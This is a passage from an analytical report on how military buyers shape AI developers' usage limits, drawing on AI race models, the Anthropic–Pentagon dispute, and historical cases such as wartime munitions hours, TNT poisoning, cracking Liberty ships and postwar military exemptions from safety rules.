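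In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) expects less from one company's restraint than from a common rule, because rivals would slow down only partially. In his illustrative calculation, three racing laboratories pass through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If such a rule limited the computing power they put into research, the period would last 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. These figures depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. The comparison between restraint by one company and restraint by all is more useful, and suggests that a single developer's refusal is a poor substitute for a rule that binds its competitors.

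Rivals do not always race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can speed up or pause at any time. They race forever if the shared risk is low, but when it is high enough, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium and profit-seeking firms can keep to a safe pace without a regulator. Hidden capabilities make this harder, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Military secrecy could have the same effect if it hid a developer's progress from its rivals. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) adds a commercial reason for delay, since a firm may wait to learn from its rivals' mistakes.

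There is little evidence from real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The researchers set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90%.

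They had expected players to behave more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In a further, unplanned analysis of 338 participants, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so or when they were falling behind. If developers behave similarly, news that a competitor has accepted the Pentagon's terms might influence them more than any estimate of the danger. But a short game between two individuals is very different from a negotiation between a company and a government.

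### Where the race models fit badly

The models capture some features of military AI well: rival states fear falling behind, several suppliers compete, and much of the work is secret. The models fit the dispute over usage policies less well.

In the economic models, safety work takes effort that could have gone into speed. Extensive testing does this, but a contract clause does not. Anthropic's bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance took no computing power away from research, but they lost the company a customer. A developer that drops such a clause gains a sale but may not finish its next AI model any sooner.

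In most of these models, the disaster also strikes everyone, including the developer that caused it. But unlawful surveillance or a mistaken air strike mainly harms people who are neither the buyer nor the seller. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The race models may therefore understate how tempted a developer would be to give way to a military buyer, since fear of a shared catastrophe mainly restrains the developers in them.

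A military buyer cares about some kinds of safety, because a targeting tool that mistakes friendly vehicles for enemy ones endangers its own users. The Pentagon could reasonably demand fewer errors and fewer refusals at the same time. Military demand might then make a system more reliable while weakening limits on who may use it and for what. An economic model with a single safety level cannot represent both effects.

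### How a small customer can have large leverage

Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year at most. In February 2026 the company stated a run rate of $14 billion, meaning its revenue at that moment scaled up to a full year. The agreement therefore came to about 0.7% of revenue:

$100 million ÷ $14,000 million ≈ 0.7%

Even if the Pentagon had spent the whole amount in one year, its share would have been only 1.4%. This figure leaves out military sales through partners such as defence contractors, so the Pentagon's total share was probably somewhat greater. But it also treats a spending ceiling as actual spending, which tends to overstate the share. In any case, a company could lose a customer of this size without much trouble.

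Being shut out of other business is more serious. President Trump's directive against Anthropic covered the whole government, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that the company's lawsuit named seventeen departments and agencies besides the Department of War, including the Treasury and Veterans Affairs. Defence contractors that build a model into their own products may also drop it. If exclusion put, hypothetically, a tenth of Anthropic's revenue at risk, the potential loss would be $1.4 billion a year, 14 times the yearly value of the agreement. The losses Anthropic actually claimed would be in the court record.

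A military contract also has value beyond the money. Approval for classified networks may reassure a bank or a hospital that a supplier can protect sensitive data. A developer learns what the military needs by doing classified work, which helps it compete for the next contract. A company that loses access loses these advantages to its replacement.

The Pentagon's threat to leave is believable because other companies will take the work. It has eight companies lined up for its classified networks, so it can more easily do without any one of them. A developer that refuses also has less reason to think its refusal will prevent the use it objects to.

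AI suppliers also have leverage over military buyers. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) warns that a supplier's policies, updates or withdrawal can change what a military is able to do in practice. A command that has built its planning around one model must retest its software and retrain its staff before it can switch. That dependence strengthens the developer's position in the short run, but also gives the Pentagon a reason to buy from several suppliers and insist on broad usage rights.

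*The End of the Foundation Model Era* goes further, describing the government's move against Anthropic as "structurally determined", part of a general pattern in which states take control of strategic technologies. This claims too much, since Anthropic refused despite the likely consequences and later won in court. Strong leverage makes concessions more likely, but a company may still refuse because it values a limit more than the business it would lose, or because it expects its civilian customers and staff to object to a concession.

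### Where defence research money leads

Governments can influence an industry by funding research as well as by buying finished products. If private investment follows that funding, a fairly small defence budget could shift the direction of a whole field.

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) examines whether it does follow, using data on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on firms in France. A simple comparison could mislead, because governments may fund industries that were about to grow anyway. The paper therefore uses predicted changes in defence research spending. Defence budgets often rise for security reasons, such as the response to the September 11 attacks, that have little to do with an industry's commercial prospects.

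In their working paper, Moretti and colleagues (2019) estimate that a 10% increase in government-funded research leads to an additional 5% to 6% in privately funded research, which means government money attracted private money instead of replacing it. For example, if a government spent $1 billion in an industry and companies spent $2 billion, another $100 million from the government would bring in $100 million to $120 million from the companies. The estimate in an earlier version was 4.3%, according to ITIF (2019), a technology policy think tank. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries, and the extra research made industries more productive.

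In AI, defence research in one country could help an ally's companies, but it could also help a rival catch up, and in several of the race models rivals are most tempted to skip precautions when they are close. It is uncertain whether the estimated foreign effect applies to frontier AI models, because it is an average over many industries and years, most of which had far less private investment than AI attracts today.

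*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) studied a much larger intervention. Between 1940 and 1945, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 research contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight US patents.

The study matched the records of all these contracts to patents from 1930 to 1970. It then compared local clusters, such as electronics in one county, by the share of their 1940s patents that the wartime office had funded. The clusters had followed similar trends before the war. By 1970, those with the most wartime funding were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than those with none. Middlesex County in Massachusetts, the centre of radar research, had ten times its pre-war level of electronics patents by 1960.

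Later government contracts and the work of the original contractors explain only part of the growth. New firms and inventors also moved in and built on one another's work. American invention as a whole made a lasting shift towards electronics and communications. Military priorities can therefore shape civilian technology long after the military stops paying for it.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because the wartime office dominated whole fields that had received little federal money before, whereas the Pentagon's 2025 agreement was worth less than 1% of one developer's revenue. A closer parallel would be military funding for an area that companies neglect, such as AI for drones that have lost their radio link.

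Neither study measures safety. Research budgets do not show how much went into testing, and patent counts do not distinguish safer designs from more dangerous ones. The wartime office's achievements included both mass-produced penicillin and pesticides such as DDT. Gross and Sampat can show that military money changed what Americans invented, but not whether the inventions became safer or whether anyone relaxed a rule to produce them.

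### What theory predicts for each form of override

Exemptions should be the most common form of military influence. A developer that can sell a looser version to the military and its usual one to everyone else gains a customer and loses little, because its civilian buyers see no change in their product, so the military does not have to threaten anyone. The looser usage policy for Claude Gov, which predates the dispute, fits this pattern.

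A military buyer's pressure on a supplier should work best when rivals will accept the buyer's terms and being excluded would cost the supplier far more than the contract is worth. Both conditions may hold for AI even though the Pentagon is a small customer. One developer's refusal is likely to affect who supplies the military more than what the military can do. If Congress imposed the same limit on every supplier, none could win business by dropping it, and the military's threat to switch to a competitor would be much weaker.

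Spillover into civilian products is harder to predict. A developer that earns 0.7% of its revenue from the military has little reason to weaken a product that brings in the other 99.3%, particularly if civilian buyers would notice. It has more reason if separate versions become expensive to maintain, or if the military's preferred version also sells well elsewhere. Research funding could also redirect civilian technology, though the wartime evidence suggests the full effect takes decades. Fear of a foreign rival might work faster, because it can lead a legislature to loosen the rules for every developer at once, whatever share of their revenue comes from the armed forces.

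## Safety in war production, 1914 to 1945

In both world wars the military was the dominant customer of entire industries, so it had far more influence over its suppliers than the Pentagon has over an AI developer when it provides less than 1% of the developer's revenue. Governments set aside some safety rules to speed up production but tightened others, partly because sick workers and broken ships caused delays.

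### Factory hours in Britain

Before 1914 British law limited how long women and young people could work in factories, and Britain subscribed to an international convention against night work for women. When war broke out, the government suspended the rules on hours in plants that made war material. Pencavel (2014) reports in *The Productivity of Working Hours* that men then commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week, a few worked more than 100, Sunday work returned, and women began to work nights. Although the suspension was very large, it was an exemption because it covered only war plants.

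Parliament also took away some of the workers' own means of protecting themselves. The Munitions of War Act 1915 banned strikes in the industry and any restriction of output. Before the war, people paid by the piece had often worked below full speed, a habit that a government committee later described as "a kind of physiological self-protection" against excessive hours. Until October 1917, workers also needed their employer's permission to move to another munitions firm.

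The Ministry of Munitions, the military buyer that supplied the army with shells, set up the Health of Munition Workers Committee in September 1915 after critics had questioned the workers' long hours. Hours were still very long the following year. In a survey of eight arms factories in the first half of 1916, 58% of boys aged 18 and under worked more than 60 hours a week, as did most of the women in a similar survey.

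In January 1916 the committee recommended an average of no more than 65 to 67 hours a week for men and a maximum of 60 for women, girls and boys. The Home Office, which was responsible for factory law, put these limits into an order that September. The committee argued mainly that the limits would not reduce total output. It especially criticised Sunday work, concluding that "seven days' labour only produces six days' output". It accepted night work for women as inevitable during the war but preferred alternating day and night shifts, because women who always worked nights produced much less. In its final report of 1918, the committee said that its earlier limits had been too high and that employers could cut hours further without losing output.

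The British government had some reason before the war to expect that shorter hours could work. In 1893 the Salford Iron Works cut its week from 53 hours to 48 and judged the experiment a success. Ministers then shortened the week at state-run plants, including the Woolwich Arsenal, which made weapons. Most private employers did not believe the results.

After the war, limits on working hours returned in a stricter form. By the early 1920s, Britain had moved to a standard 48-hour week, mainly through agreements between employers and unions rather than legislation. The unions would probably have pressed for this anyway, so the committee's research was only part of the reason for the change.

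### What the extra hours produced

Pencavel tested the committee's claim against its own records. The physiologist H. M. Vernon, one of the committee's investigators, had collected the weekly hours and output of about 210 workers at a large factory in the Midlands. There were two groups of women, one of men and one of youths, and each group did a different job, such as shaping fuse bodies or cutting screw threads. The factory kept good output records because it paid by the piece. The data are 122 weekly averages, mostly from 1916, for weeks of 24 to 72.5 hours.

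Output rose in proportion to the time worked, up to about 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. Workers produced roughly as much in 56 hours as in 70.

Working without a day off also reduced output, by about 10% when Pencavel compared weeks of equal length with and without Sunday work. He estimated that six eight-hour days produced slightly more than seven ten-hour days, despite being 22 hours shorter. A follow-up, *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (Pencavel, 2016), examined whether a long week also reduces output in the weeks after it, because people have too little time to recover.

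The exact number of weekly hours at which output peaked is uncertain. Few of the weeks in the data were longer than 63 hours, and in Pencavel's simpler equations the peak is at 64 or 67. He concludes more cautiously that output responds little to additional hours above 60. The data come from one factory and leave out people who were too ill to work, which makes long hours look less harmful than they were. Workers may also have pushed through fatigue for the sake of the war, so very long weeks might have produced even less in peacetime.

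The suspension did help the army, because moving from a 45-hour week to a 55-hour week produced more shells, and no study of fatigue suggests otherwise. But weeks of 70 hours or more, which did the most harm to workers, brought almost no military benefit. Even the committee's first limit for men was above the weekly hours at which output is estimated to have peaked, although the committee may have been counting scheduled hours, which are longer than the hours people actually work.

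### Poisoning by TNT

Britain's munitions workers also faced TNT poisoning, a hazard few people had encountered before the war. Workers who filled shells absorbed TNT through their skin and lungs, and in some it destroyed the liver, a condition known as toxic jaundice. The danger arose because production had grown faster than the precautions, not because the government had relaxed a rule.

Because doctors had to report cases to the Home Office, officials could follow the numbers. Hansard (1916), the official record of Parliament, gives 95 cases of TNT poisoning and 28 deaths for the first nine months of 1916. Deaths were rising, with 21 of the 28 occurring in the last three of those months, according to the previous day's Hansard (1916). Government figures in Hansard (1918) show another 86 cases and 23 deaths in the final quarter of 1916, bringing the year's total to 181 cases and 51 deaths.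 In the final quarter of 1917 there were only 29 cases and 4 deaths, a drop of about two-thirds in cases and more than four-fifths in deaths from the same quarter a year earlier.

The government credited its preventive measures. The TNT rules barred women from working with the explosive for more than a fortnight at a time except in cases of necessity, so factories rotated workers between TNT and other jobs. At the end of 1917 the Medical Research Committee also published a report on the causes and prevention of the poisoning, according to The National Archives. Aircraft dope, a varnish, had also caused toxic jaundice, but those cases stopped once manufacturers removed the harmful ingredient.

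Two incidents show how the rules could leave people unprotected. In 1918 ministers had to explain why one factory had not rotated its workers, and answered that the building had been incomplete. The exception for necessity had allowed production to begin before the factory was ready to rotate them. Hansard (1916) records the death of a woman who had worked as a government examiner at a private plant. She was not an employee of the firm, and nobody had applied the usual precautions to her because of a misunderstanding about her position.

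The figures probably missed a good deal of harm. The National Archives describes the case of Lily, an explosives worker. In August 1917 a doctor signed her off work with "slight" poisoning. She returned less than three weeks later, against her will by her own account, and her baby was later stillborn. She tried to claim compensation from the Ministry of Munitions. A count of severe jaundice and deaths would not have included her illness or the stillbirth.

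### Labour rules and shipyards in the United States

American limits on working hours mostly came from the states. Many states capped women's hours or barred women from night work, and during the Second World War they generally kept these laws but waived them for particular employers. A plant with war orders would apply to the state labour department for a temporary permit. New York's legislature, for example, let the state's industrial commissioner grant firms in war production dispensations from the labour law.

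The main federal law, the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, required employers to pay time and a half after 40 hours a week but did not limit adults' hours. Congress kept the overtime rule throughout the war. The Walsh-Healey Act of 1936 set further conditions for federal contractors, including safe workplaces. Only the Secretary of Labor could grant an exception to these conditions, and the department that wanted one, including a military one, first had to find in writing that the condition would seriously impair government business.

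The injury rate in American manufacturing rose as the country rearmed, peaked around 1943 and then declined. The waivers may have contributed to the rise, but so did the millions of new workers in unfamiliar jobs, and the two effects cannot be separated using a national rate.

Shipyards were among the more dangerous workplaces. In 1943 the Navy and the Maritime Commission, the civilian agency that ordered merchant ships, issued joint minimum safety and health requirements for the yards that built for them. This was a clear case of a military buyer raising a standard, because private yards had no comparable national code and the two agencies together were their main customers.

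The requirements covered asbestos, which yards used to insulate pipes and boilers on the Navy's own ships. Yards had to separate dusty work from other jobs, use ventilation or respirators, and give the workers regular medical examinations. Doctors already knew that the dust could scar the lungs. But yards often did not follow the rules, and neither agency had a strong wartime reason to enforce them, because asbestos diseases usually take decades to appear and hardly anyone became too ill to build ships before the war ended. Epidemiologists later found high rates of asbestos disease among people who had worked in the wartime yards, although many had also been exposed in later jobs.

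### Ships that broke in the cold

The best-documented product failure of the period involved the Liberty ship, a plain, slow cargo vessel that the United States mass-produced to replace the ships that German submarines were sinking. The Truman Committee's *Investigation of the National Defense Program* (1944), a confidential print from the Senate committee on war production, traced the ship's progress. The first Liberty ship took 244 days from keel laying to delivery, but by 1944 the average had fallen to about 42.

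Much of the saving came from welding the steel plates instead of riveting them. Until about 1936, American yards had welded few merchant vessels larger than barges. The government's marine inspectors and the classification societies, which certify ships for insurers, then judged this experience enough to justify welding large ships. They approved a fairly new method for thousands of wartime ships at once, without waiving a rule.

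In January 1943 the tanker *Schenectady* broke in half while moored in Portland, Oregon. Another tanker, the *Esso Manhattan*, broke in two off New Jersey about ten weeks later. The Coast Guard asked for an inquiry, and the Secretary of the Navy appointed a board. Its members came from the Navy, the Coast Guard, the Maritime Commission and the American Bureau of Shipping, a classification society, so several were investigating work that their own organisations had ordered or approved.

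The U.S. Coast Guard's *Proceedings of the Merchant Marine Council* (1944) printed the board's interim findings. TWI, a welding research organisation, cites the number of fractured ships given in the final report of 1946. *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality* (Cushing, 2016) provides the final figures for the worst cases. It defends the builder of the *Schenectady* but quotes the board's conclusions.

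| | Interim report, to April 1944 | Final report, 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Welded ships examined | 2,993 | 4,694 |
| Ships with a fracture of any size | 432 | 970 |
| Ships whose main deck (or, in the final report, bottom) broke right across | 20 | 25 |
| Ships lost | 6 | 8 |
| People dead or missing | 10 | 26 |

About one ship in five had cracked by the end, but only about one in 190 broke completely. The public associated the problem with Liberty ships. Time reported that the Truman Committee, in its hearings, found serious failures in 62 of the 1,917 Liberty ships delivered by February 1944. The Navy's board stressed that other types of ship cracked too.

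**Causes.** Steel that bends when warm may snap when cold, especially where a notch, such as a square hatch corner or a flaw in a weld, concentrates the strain. This weakness is called notch sensitivity. A crack in a riveted hull often stops at the edge of a plate, but a welded hull is effectively one piece of metal, so the crack can keep going. The Truman Committee's print lists 679 fractures up to May 1944, of which 424 happened between December and March.

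The rush to build also contributed. According to the interim report, shipyards had detailed plans for the order in which to weld the parts, but early in the war there was "general disregard" of them wherever they seemed to slow production. Competent welders, supervisors and inspectors were scarce, partly because the armed forces were drafting them. At sea, the ships carried heavy loads and had to keep up with their convoys through storms that a peacetime captain might have avoided.

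Almost all the steel met its specifications, but the specifications did not test for notch sensitivity. In its final report, the board called them "not sufficiently selective" to exclude the dangerous steel. Inspectors could therefore follow every rule about the material and still approve a plate that would break in a cold sea.

The board believed that the United States could not have built so many ships so quickly without welding. The ships did a great deal of work before any of them broke, and the eight lost were far fewer than the number submarines sank. On this evidence, the decision to weld was probably right, even though the board found serious faults in how the yards carried it out.

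But the quality of Liberty ships fell as yards built them faster, and the production figures left this out. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used government archives to study Calship, one of the largest yards. Economists had often cited Liberty ships as proof that workers become more productive with practice. Thompson found that as Calship's output per worker rose, so did its investment in equipment and the chance that its ships would develop serious fractures. In the published version, Thompson (2001) concluded that lower quality accounted for part of the industry's measured productivity gain.

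Designers rounded the hatch corners on Liberty ships, and the yards improved their methods, according to engineering material from UNC Charlotte. The ships also received riveted joints along the deck to stop cracks from spreading. The authorities fitted these to existing ships only as fast as "military considerations" allowed, so the military demand that had helped cause the cracking also delayed the repairs. By 1946 the board considered the cracking under control.

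The standard for materials took longer to improve, and by then the ships had new owners. In December 1948 the tanker *Capitan*, which the US Navy had used during the war and Argentina had recently bought, broke in two while under tow to Baltimore. Williams and Meyerson (1949), in *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan*, traced the break to cracks at a spot that an earlier bump had damaged. In a covering letter, the Ship Structure Committee, a group of the military and civilian agencies concerned with ships, noted that the steel had met the standards of its day. The committee was working on better specifications for new ships, but had found nothing better for old ones than barriers to stop the cracks.

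Civilians inherited ships with wartime faults, though shipbuilding later benefited from the research those faults prompted. The faults could be deadly, but it is hard to tell whether they caused a particular loss. The tanker *Pendleton*, another wartime ship, broke in half off New England in 1952. It had run aground the previous year, and Cushing thinks nobody will ever determine whether that contributed.

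**Lifesaving equipment.** The Coast Guard, which operated as part of the Navy during the war, also set safety rules for merchant ships. The same issue of its *Proceedings* shows that it decided case by case how much safety to require in wartime. In April 1943 it adopted a better standard for life rafts but let manufacturers continue making the old type because materials were scarce. In June 1944, two days after hearing that the new rafts were in mass production, it withdrew approval of the old ones for new installations. Old rafts already on board could stay if in good condition.

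The Coast Guard also refused a request to lower the buoyancy test for 10,000 to 15,000 used life preservers. It preferred to salvage their filling and make new ones that would pass. After survivors reported that lifeboat compasses were practically useless, the Coast Guard tested them, found that they jammed in metal boats, and approved a stricter specification. The military regulator therefore tightened some civilian standards in the middle of the war. The raft exemption ended once the shortage that had justified it was over.

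### How well the comparison fits AI

Officials corrected these wartime problems when they could see and count them. TNT turned workers' skin yellow and could kill them within months. Cracked decks were easy to see, and American Bureau of Shipping surveyors examined damaged ships in ports around the world. The Navy's board also knew the number of welded ships, so it could calculate how often they failed.

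An AI model's mistakes may be much less visible. If a model leaves an important fact out of an intelligence summary, the analyst may never find out. A mistaken air strike is easier to notice, but investigators would still have to work out whether the error came from the model, the data or the user. When the work is classified, people outside the military cannot count the failures or compare them with the number of times the model was used.

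Asbestos is the better comparison for harm that appears late. The Navy knew about the danger and had written a sensible rule, but the damage did not interfere with the war, so the rule had little effect. Surveillance could follow the same pattern. People whose data a model has analysed may not learn of it for years, if ever, and their loss of privacy would not make the military's system work worse.

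The welded ships' steel passed inspection because the inspectors were measuring the wrong property. An AI model could similarly pass every test in a military contract and then fail in an unusual combination of circumstances that the tests did not cover. A developer can replace a faulty model in days if the customer accepts the update, whereas a ship had to wait for a dock. But every copy of a model has the same fault, so they could all fail at once, which did not happen with even the worst welded designs.

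The military's motives also limit the analogy. The Ministry of Munitions supported shorter hours when its committee showed that exhausting workers did not increase shell production, and the Navy wanted ships that would not break apart. A military buyer today has the same reason to want a reliable AI model, but not to want a developer's ban on mass surveillance. The wartime cases therefore give much more reason for optimism about reliability than about limits on use.

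Britain's suspension of its limits on working hours and the American permits for war plants were responses to wars that ended. The Defense Production Act succeeded some American wartime powers over industry, but most of the labour waivers lapsed. The Pentagon's demand for AI does not depend on a declared war, so if a developer drops a limit now, there is no end of a war at which it would be expected to restore it.

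## Military exemptions from civilian safety rules since 1945

Most wartime relaxations of safety rules ended with the wars. After 1945, however, the United States kept large permanent forces, and some of their exemptions from civilian rules lasted for decades. The best documented exemptions involve nuclear weapons plants, experimental drugs for soldiers, and military aircraft that do not broadcast their position. A Navy specification for firefighting foam, by contrast, became the rule for civilian airports. Courts, accident investigators and Congress forced most of the changes to these arrangements, usually after people had been harmed.

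### Nuclear weapons plants

The plants that made US nuclear weapons never needed a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian power reactors and can shut them down. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, made the weapons that the armed forces wanted and also set the safety rules for making them. In 1974 Congress gave the commission's licensing work to the new regulator. The weapons plants passed to what became the Department of Energy, which kept writing its own safety rules for the contractors that ran them. Federal workplace inspectors had no authority over the plants either, because the law they enforce does not cover conditions that another federal agency already regulates.

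In 1976 Congress passed the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, a general law on hazardous waste. It applied to federal sites except where it would be inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act. The Energy Department took this to mean that its weapons plants were exempt altogether. One of them, Y-12 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had used mercury in the 1950s and early 1960s to process lithium for hydrogen bombs. In 1983 the department disclosed that the plant had lost or could not account for more than two million pounds of mercury.

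The Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation sued the Department of Energy over its Y-12 nuclear weapons plant. In *LEAF v. Hodel* (1984), a federal court in Tennessee held that the plant had to follow the hazardous waste law for its chemical waste and was breaking the Clean Water Act by discharging pollutants without a permit. Purely radioactive material stayed under the Atomic Energy Act. For years, the department had relied on an exemption much wider than the one Congress had written. The same could happen with a military exemption in an AI law, since the exempt agency is usually the first to decide how far the exemption reaches.

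States could now demand permits but had trouble punishing violations. When Ohio sought fines over a uranium plant at Fernald, the Supreme Court ruled in *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992) that Congress had not clearly allowed states to fine a federal agency for past offences. Within six months, Congress allowed such fines for hazardous waste violations in the Federal Facility Compliance Act. The act also required the Energy Department to agree with states on plans for treating waste that is both radioactive and chemically hazardous.

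The president can exempt a federal site from the hazardous waste law for a year at a time if the country's paramount interest requires it. President Clinton did this in 1995 for an Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, after workers claimed in court that waste burned in open pits had made them ill. His successors kept renewing the exemption.

In 2000 Congress set up a scheme to compensate people who had fallen ill after working in the nuclear weapons complex. The law acknowledged that the government had put workers at risk without their knowledge or consent, partly because it feared bad publicity and demands for hazard pay. The scheme pays $150,000 and medical costs for certain cancers and for lung disease caused by beryllium, a toxic metal used in warheads. Congress added benefits in 2004, and total payments have passed $20 billion.

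That sum is a poor measure of how many people the plants harmed. Where the plants' records are too incomplete to estimate someone's radiation dose, the scheme can presume that the work caused the cancer, so it pays some people whose cancer had another cause.

Harm to neighbours is even harder to establish. The Hanford plant in Washington state released large amounts of radioactive iodine, mostly in the 1940s. A federally funded study later examined about 3,400 people who had been young children in the area and found no link between their estimated dose and thyroid disease. Researchers had to reconstruct the doses decades afterwards, so the study could have missed a small effect.

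The Energy Department's recent accounts estimate its future environmental costs at more than $500 billion, most of it for cleaning up former weapons sites. At Hanford, 177 underground tanks hold about 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste. Treating waste properly at the time would also have cost money, so the exemption from civilian safety rules did not cause the whole bill.

U.S. nuclear weapons plants still largely regulate their own nuclear safety. Since 1988 the independent Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has inspected the plants and made recommendations, but it cannot order the Department of Energy to follow them.

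### A strict military programme

The Navy's reactors do not need a civilian licence either, but their record is far better. Hyman Rickover, an engineering officer, started the programme in the late 1940s and ran it until 1982. By its own count, the Navy has operated reactors for a combined total of more than 7,000 years without a reactor accident. It lost two nuclear submarines in the 1960s, *Thresher* and *Scorpion*, but has not attributed either loss to a reactor accident. Much of the detail is secret, but federal surveys of harbours support the claim that the ships release very little radioactivity.

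One office controls the design, purchase and operation of the reactors and the training of their crews, and it can reject a supplier's work. Its director serves for eight years, longer than most administrations last, and holds posts in both the Navy and the Energy Department. The office has asked the civilian regulator to review new reactor designs, though it does not need the regulator's approval.

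The Navy had strong reasons to be careful. Sailors sleep near the reactor, foreign ports can refuse entry to its ships, and a serious accident could have ended the programme. Managers at the weapons plants faced monthly production targets, while the cancers appeared decades later. Two programmes are too few to prove that incentives made the difference, but the explanation fits the wartime record, in which the Navy dealt with cracking ships much faster than with asbestos.

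The Navy would have similar reasons to be careful with an AI model that helps steer a submarine, but not with one that sorts through civilians' data, because that model's errors would mostly hurt people outside the Navy. Enforcing strict standards also takes staff, and the Pentagon's office for responsible AI has been understaffed.

### Drugs without consent

Since 1962, US law has required researchers to get people's consent before giving them an unapproved drug. The law made an exception where consent was not feasible or where asking for it would be against the patient's interests.

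In 1990 US forces were preparing to fight Iraq, which had used chemical weapons in the 1980s. The Pentagon asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to accept that consent was not feasible in combat, arguing that a soldier who refused protection could endanger the rest of the unit. That December the FDA issued a rule that let its commissioner waive consent for a specific drug in a specific operation. It then granted waivers for pyridostigmine bromide, a pill that makes the antidotes to one nerve agent work better, and for a vaccine against botulinum toxin.

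In *Doe v. Sullivan* (1991), a soldier suing under a pseudonym challenged a Food and Drug Administration rule that let the military give troops unapproved drugs without their consent in combat. A federal appeals court upheld the rule after the Gulf War had ended. The opinion, by future Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, found that the law's exception for cases where obtaining consent is "not feasible" was broad enough to cover combat.

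The Pentagon estimated that about 250,000 troops took some of the pills and about 8,000 received the vaccine, which commanders eventually made voluntary. Nobody could measure the benefit, because Iraq is not known to have attacked the troops with nerve gas. The uncertainty about harm is less excusable, because soldiers took the pills from blister packs when ordered and the military mostly kept no record of how many each had taken. After the war, many veterans reported lasting pain, fatigue and memory problems. A federal advisory committee concluded in 2008 that the pills were one of the causes, but expert panels at the Institute of Medicine considered the evidence insufficient.

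In 1998 Congress took the power to waive consent away from the FDA and gave it to the president alone, who must make the decision in writing. No president is publicly known to have used it. The exemption remains in law, but an elected official must answer for its use. Few of the waivers that could apply to military AI require this. The 2024 national security memorandum, for instance, left the decision to an agency's chief AI officer.

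The Pentagon began vaccinating all troops against anthrax in 1998. The vaccine had been licensed since 1970, so the department saw no need for consent or a waiver. Some soldiers refused and lost their careers. Others sued, arguing that the licence covered infection through the skin but not anthrax that an enemy spreads through the air, which would make the vaccine experimental for the military's purpose. In *Doe v. Rumsfeld*, a federal judge in Washington agreed in December 2003 and stopped compulsory vaccination. Within days, the FDA declared that the licence covered inhaled anthrax. The judge set this decision aside in October 2004 because the agency had not given the public a proper chance to comment.

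The Pentagon then turned to a new legal route, emergency use authorisation, which lets the FDA allow an unapproved product, or an unapproved use of an approved one, if the product "may be effective" and its likely benefits outweigh its risks. Full approval requires much stronger evidence. The FDA issued its first such authorisation in January 2005, for the anthrax vaccine. Soldiers could now refuse the vaccine, and roughly half did. The FDA completed its review properly in December 2005, and compulsory vaccination resumed in 2007.

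Congress first created emergency use authorisation in a defence act of November 2003, for military emergencies only. Eight months later it extended the power to civilian emergencies, and the FDA used it for flu drugs in 2009 and for covid-19 vaccines from December 2020. Military demand was only part of the reason for the extension, because the anthrax letters of 2001 had also made Congress worry about attacks on civilians.

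The evidence behind authorisations under the looser standard varied in strength. For the covid-19 vaccines, the FDA asked for large trials that went well beyond the legal minimum, and vaccination saved a great many lives. The agency also authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for covid-19 patients in March 2020, but revoked the authorisation in June after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work.

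**The 2017 compromise.** Military doctors wanted freeze-dried plasma, which helps wounded soldiers survive blood loss and needs no refrigeration. French forces already used it, but the FDA had not approved it. Congress's defence bill for fiscal 2018 would have let the Pentagon authorise unapproved medical products for use in military emergencies. The FDA and several members of the health committees objected that this would split responsibility for the safety of medicines between two agencies.

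Under a separate law passed that December, the FDA still decided which products to authorise, but it had to review the military's priorities faster and could now authorise products for a wider range of battlefield threats. It authorised the French plasma in July 2018, about seven months after the law passed, and still judged the evidence itself. This is a useful precedent for AI, where the Pentagon also complains of delay. A fast track addresses that complaint without an exemption, but it requires a competent civilian regulator, and the United States has no equivalent of the FDA for frontier models.

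### Firefighting foam

In 1967 a fire on the aircraft carrier *Forrestal* killed 134 sailors. The Navy soon adopted a new foam that its research laboratory had developed with 3M. The foam used fluorinated chemicals from the PFAS group, which hardly break down in nature, to spread a thin film over burning fuel and cut off the vapour. The Navy's 1969 specification set demanding fire tests and required the fluorinated ingredients.

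The FAA, which regulates civil aviation, requires commercial airports to keep firefighting foam. From 2006 it told airports that the film-forming foam they bought had to meet the Navy's specification. Nothing indicates that the Pentagon pressed for this requirement. The specification was strict and ready to use, and it came with a list of products that had passed. It may well have saved lives in fires, but it kept American airports on fluorinated foam while Heathrow and other large airports abroad switched to fluorine-free foam.

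Crews at bases and airports sprayed firefighting foam containing PFAS in training for decades, and the chemicals reached groundwater. In 2023, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one of them, PFOA, as a cause of cancer. The Pentagon has listed more than 700 installations where it used or may have released PFAS. Factories and consumer products also contributed to the pollution. In 2023, 3M agreed to pay US water suppliers at least $10.3 billion. A judge had earlier refused to grant the company immunity as a government contractor before trial, partly because of evidence that it had not told the government everything it knew.

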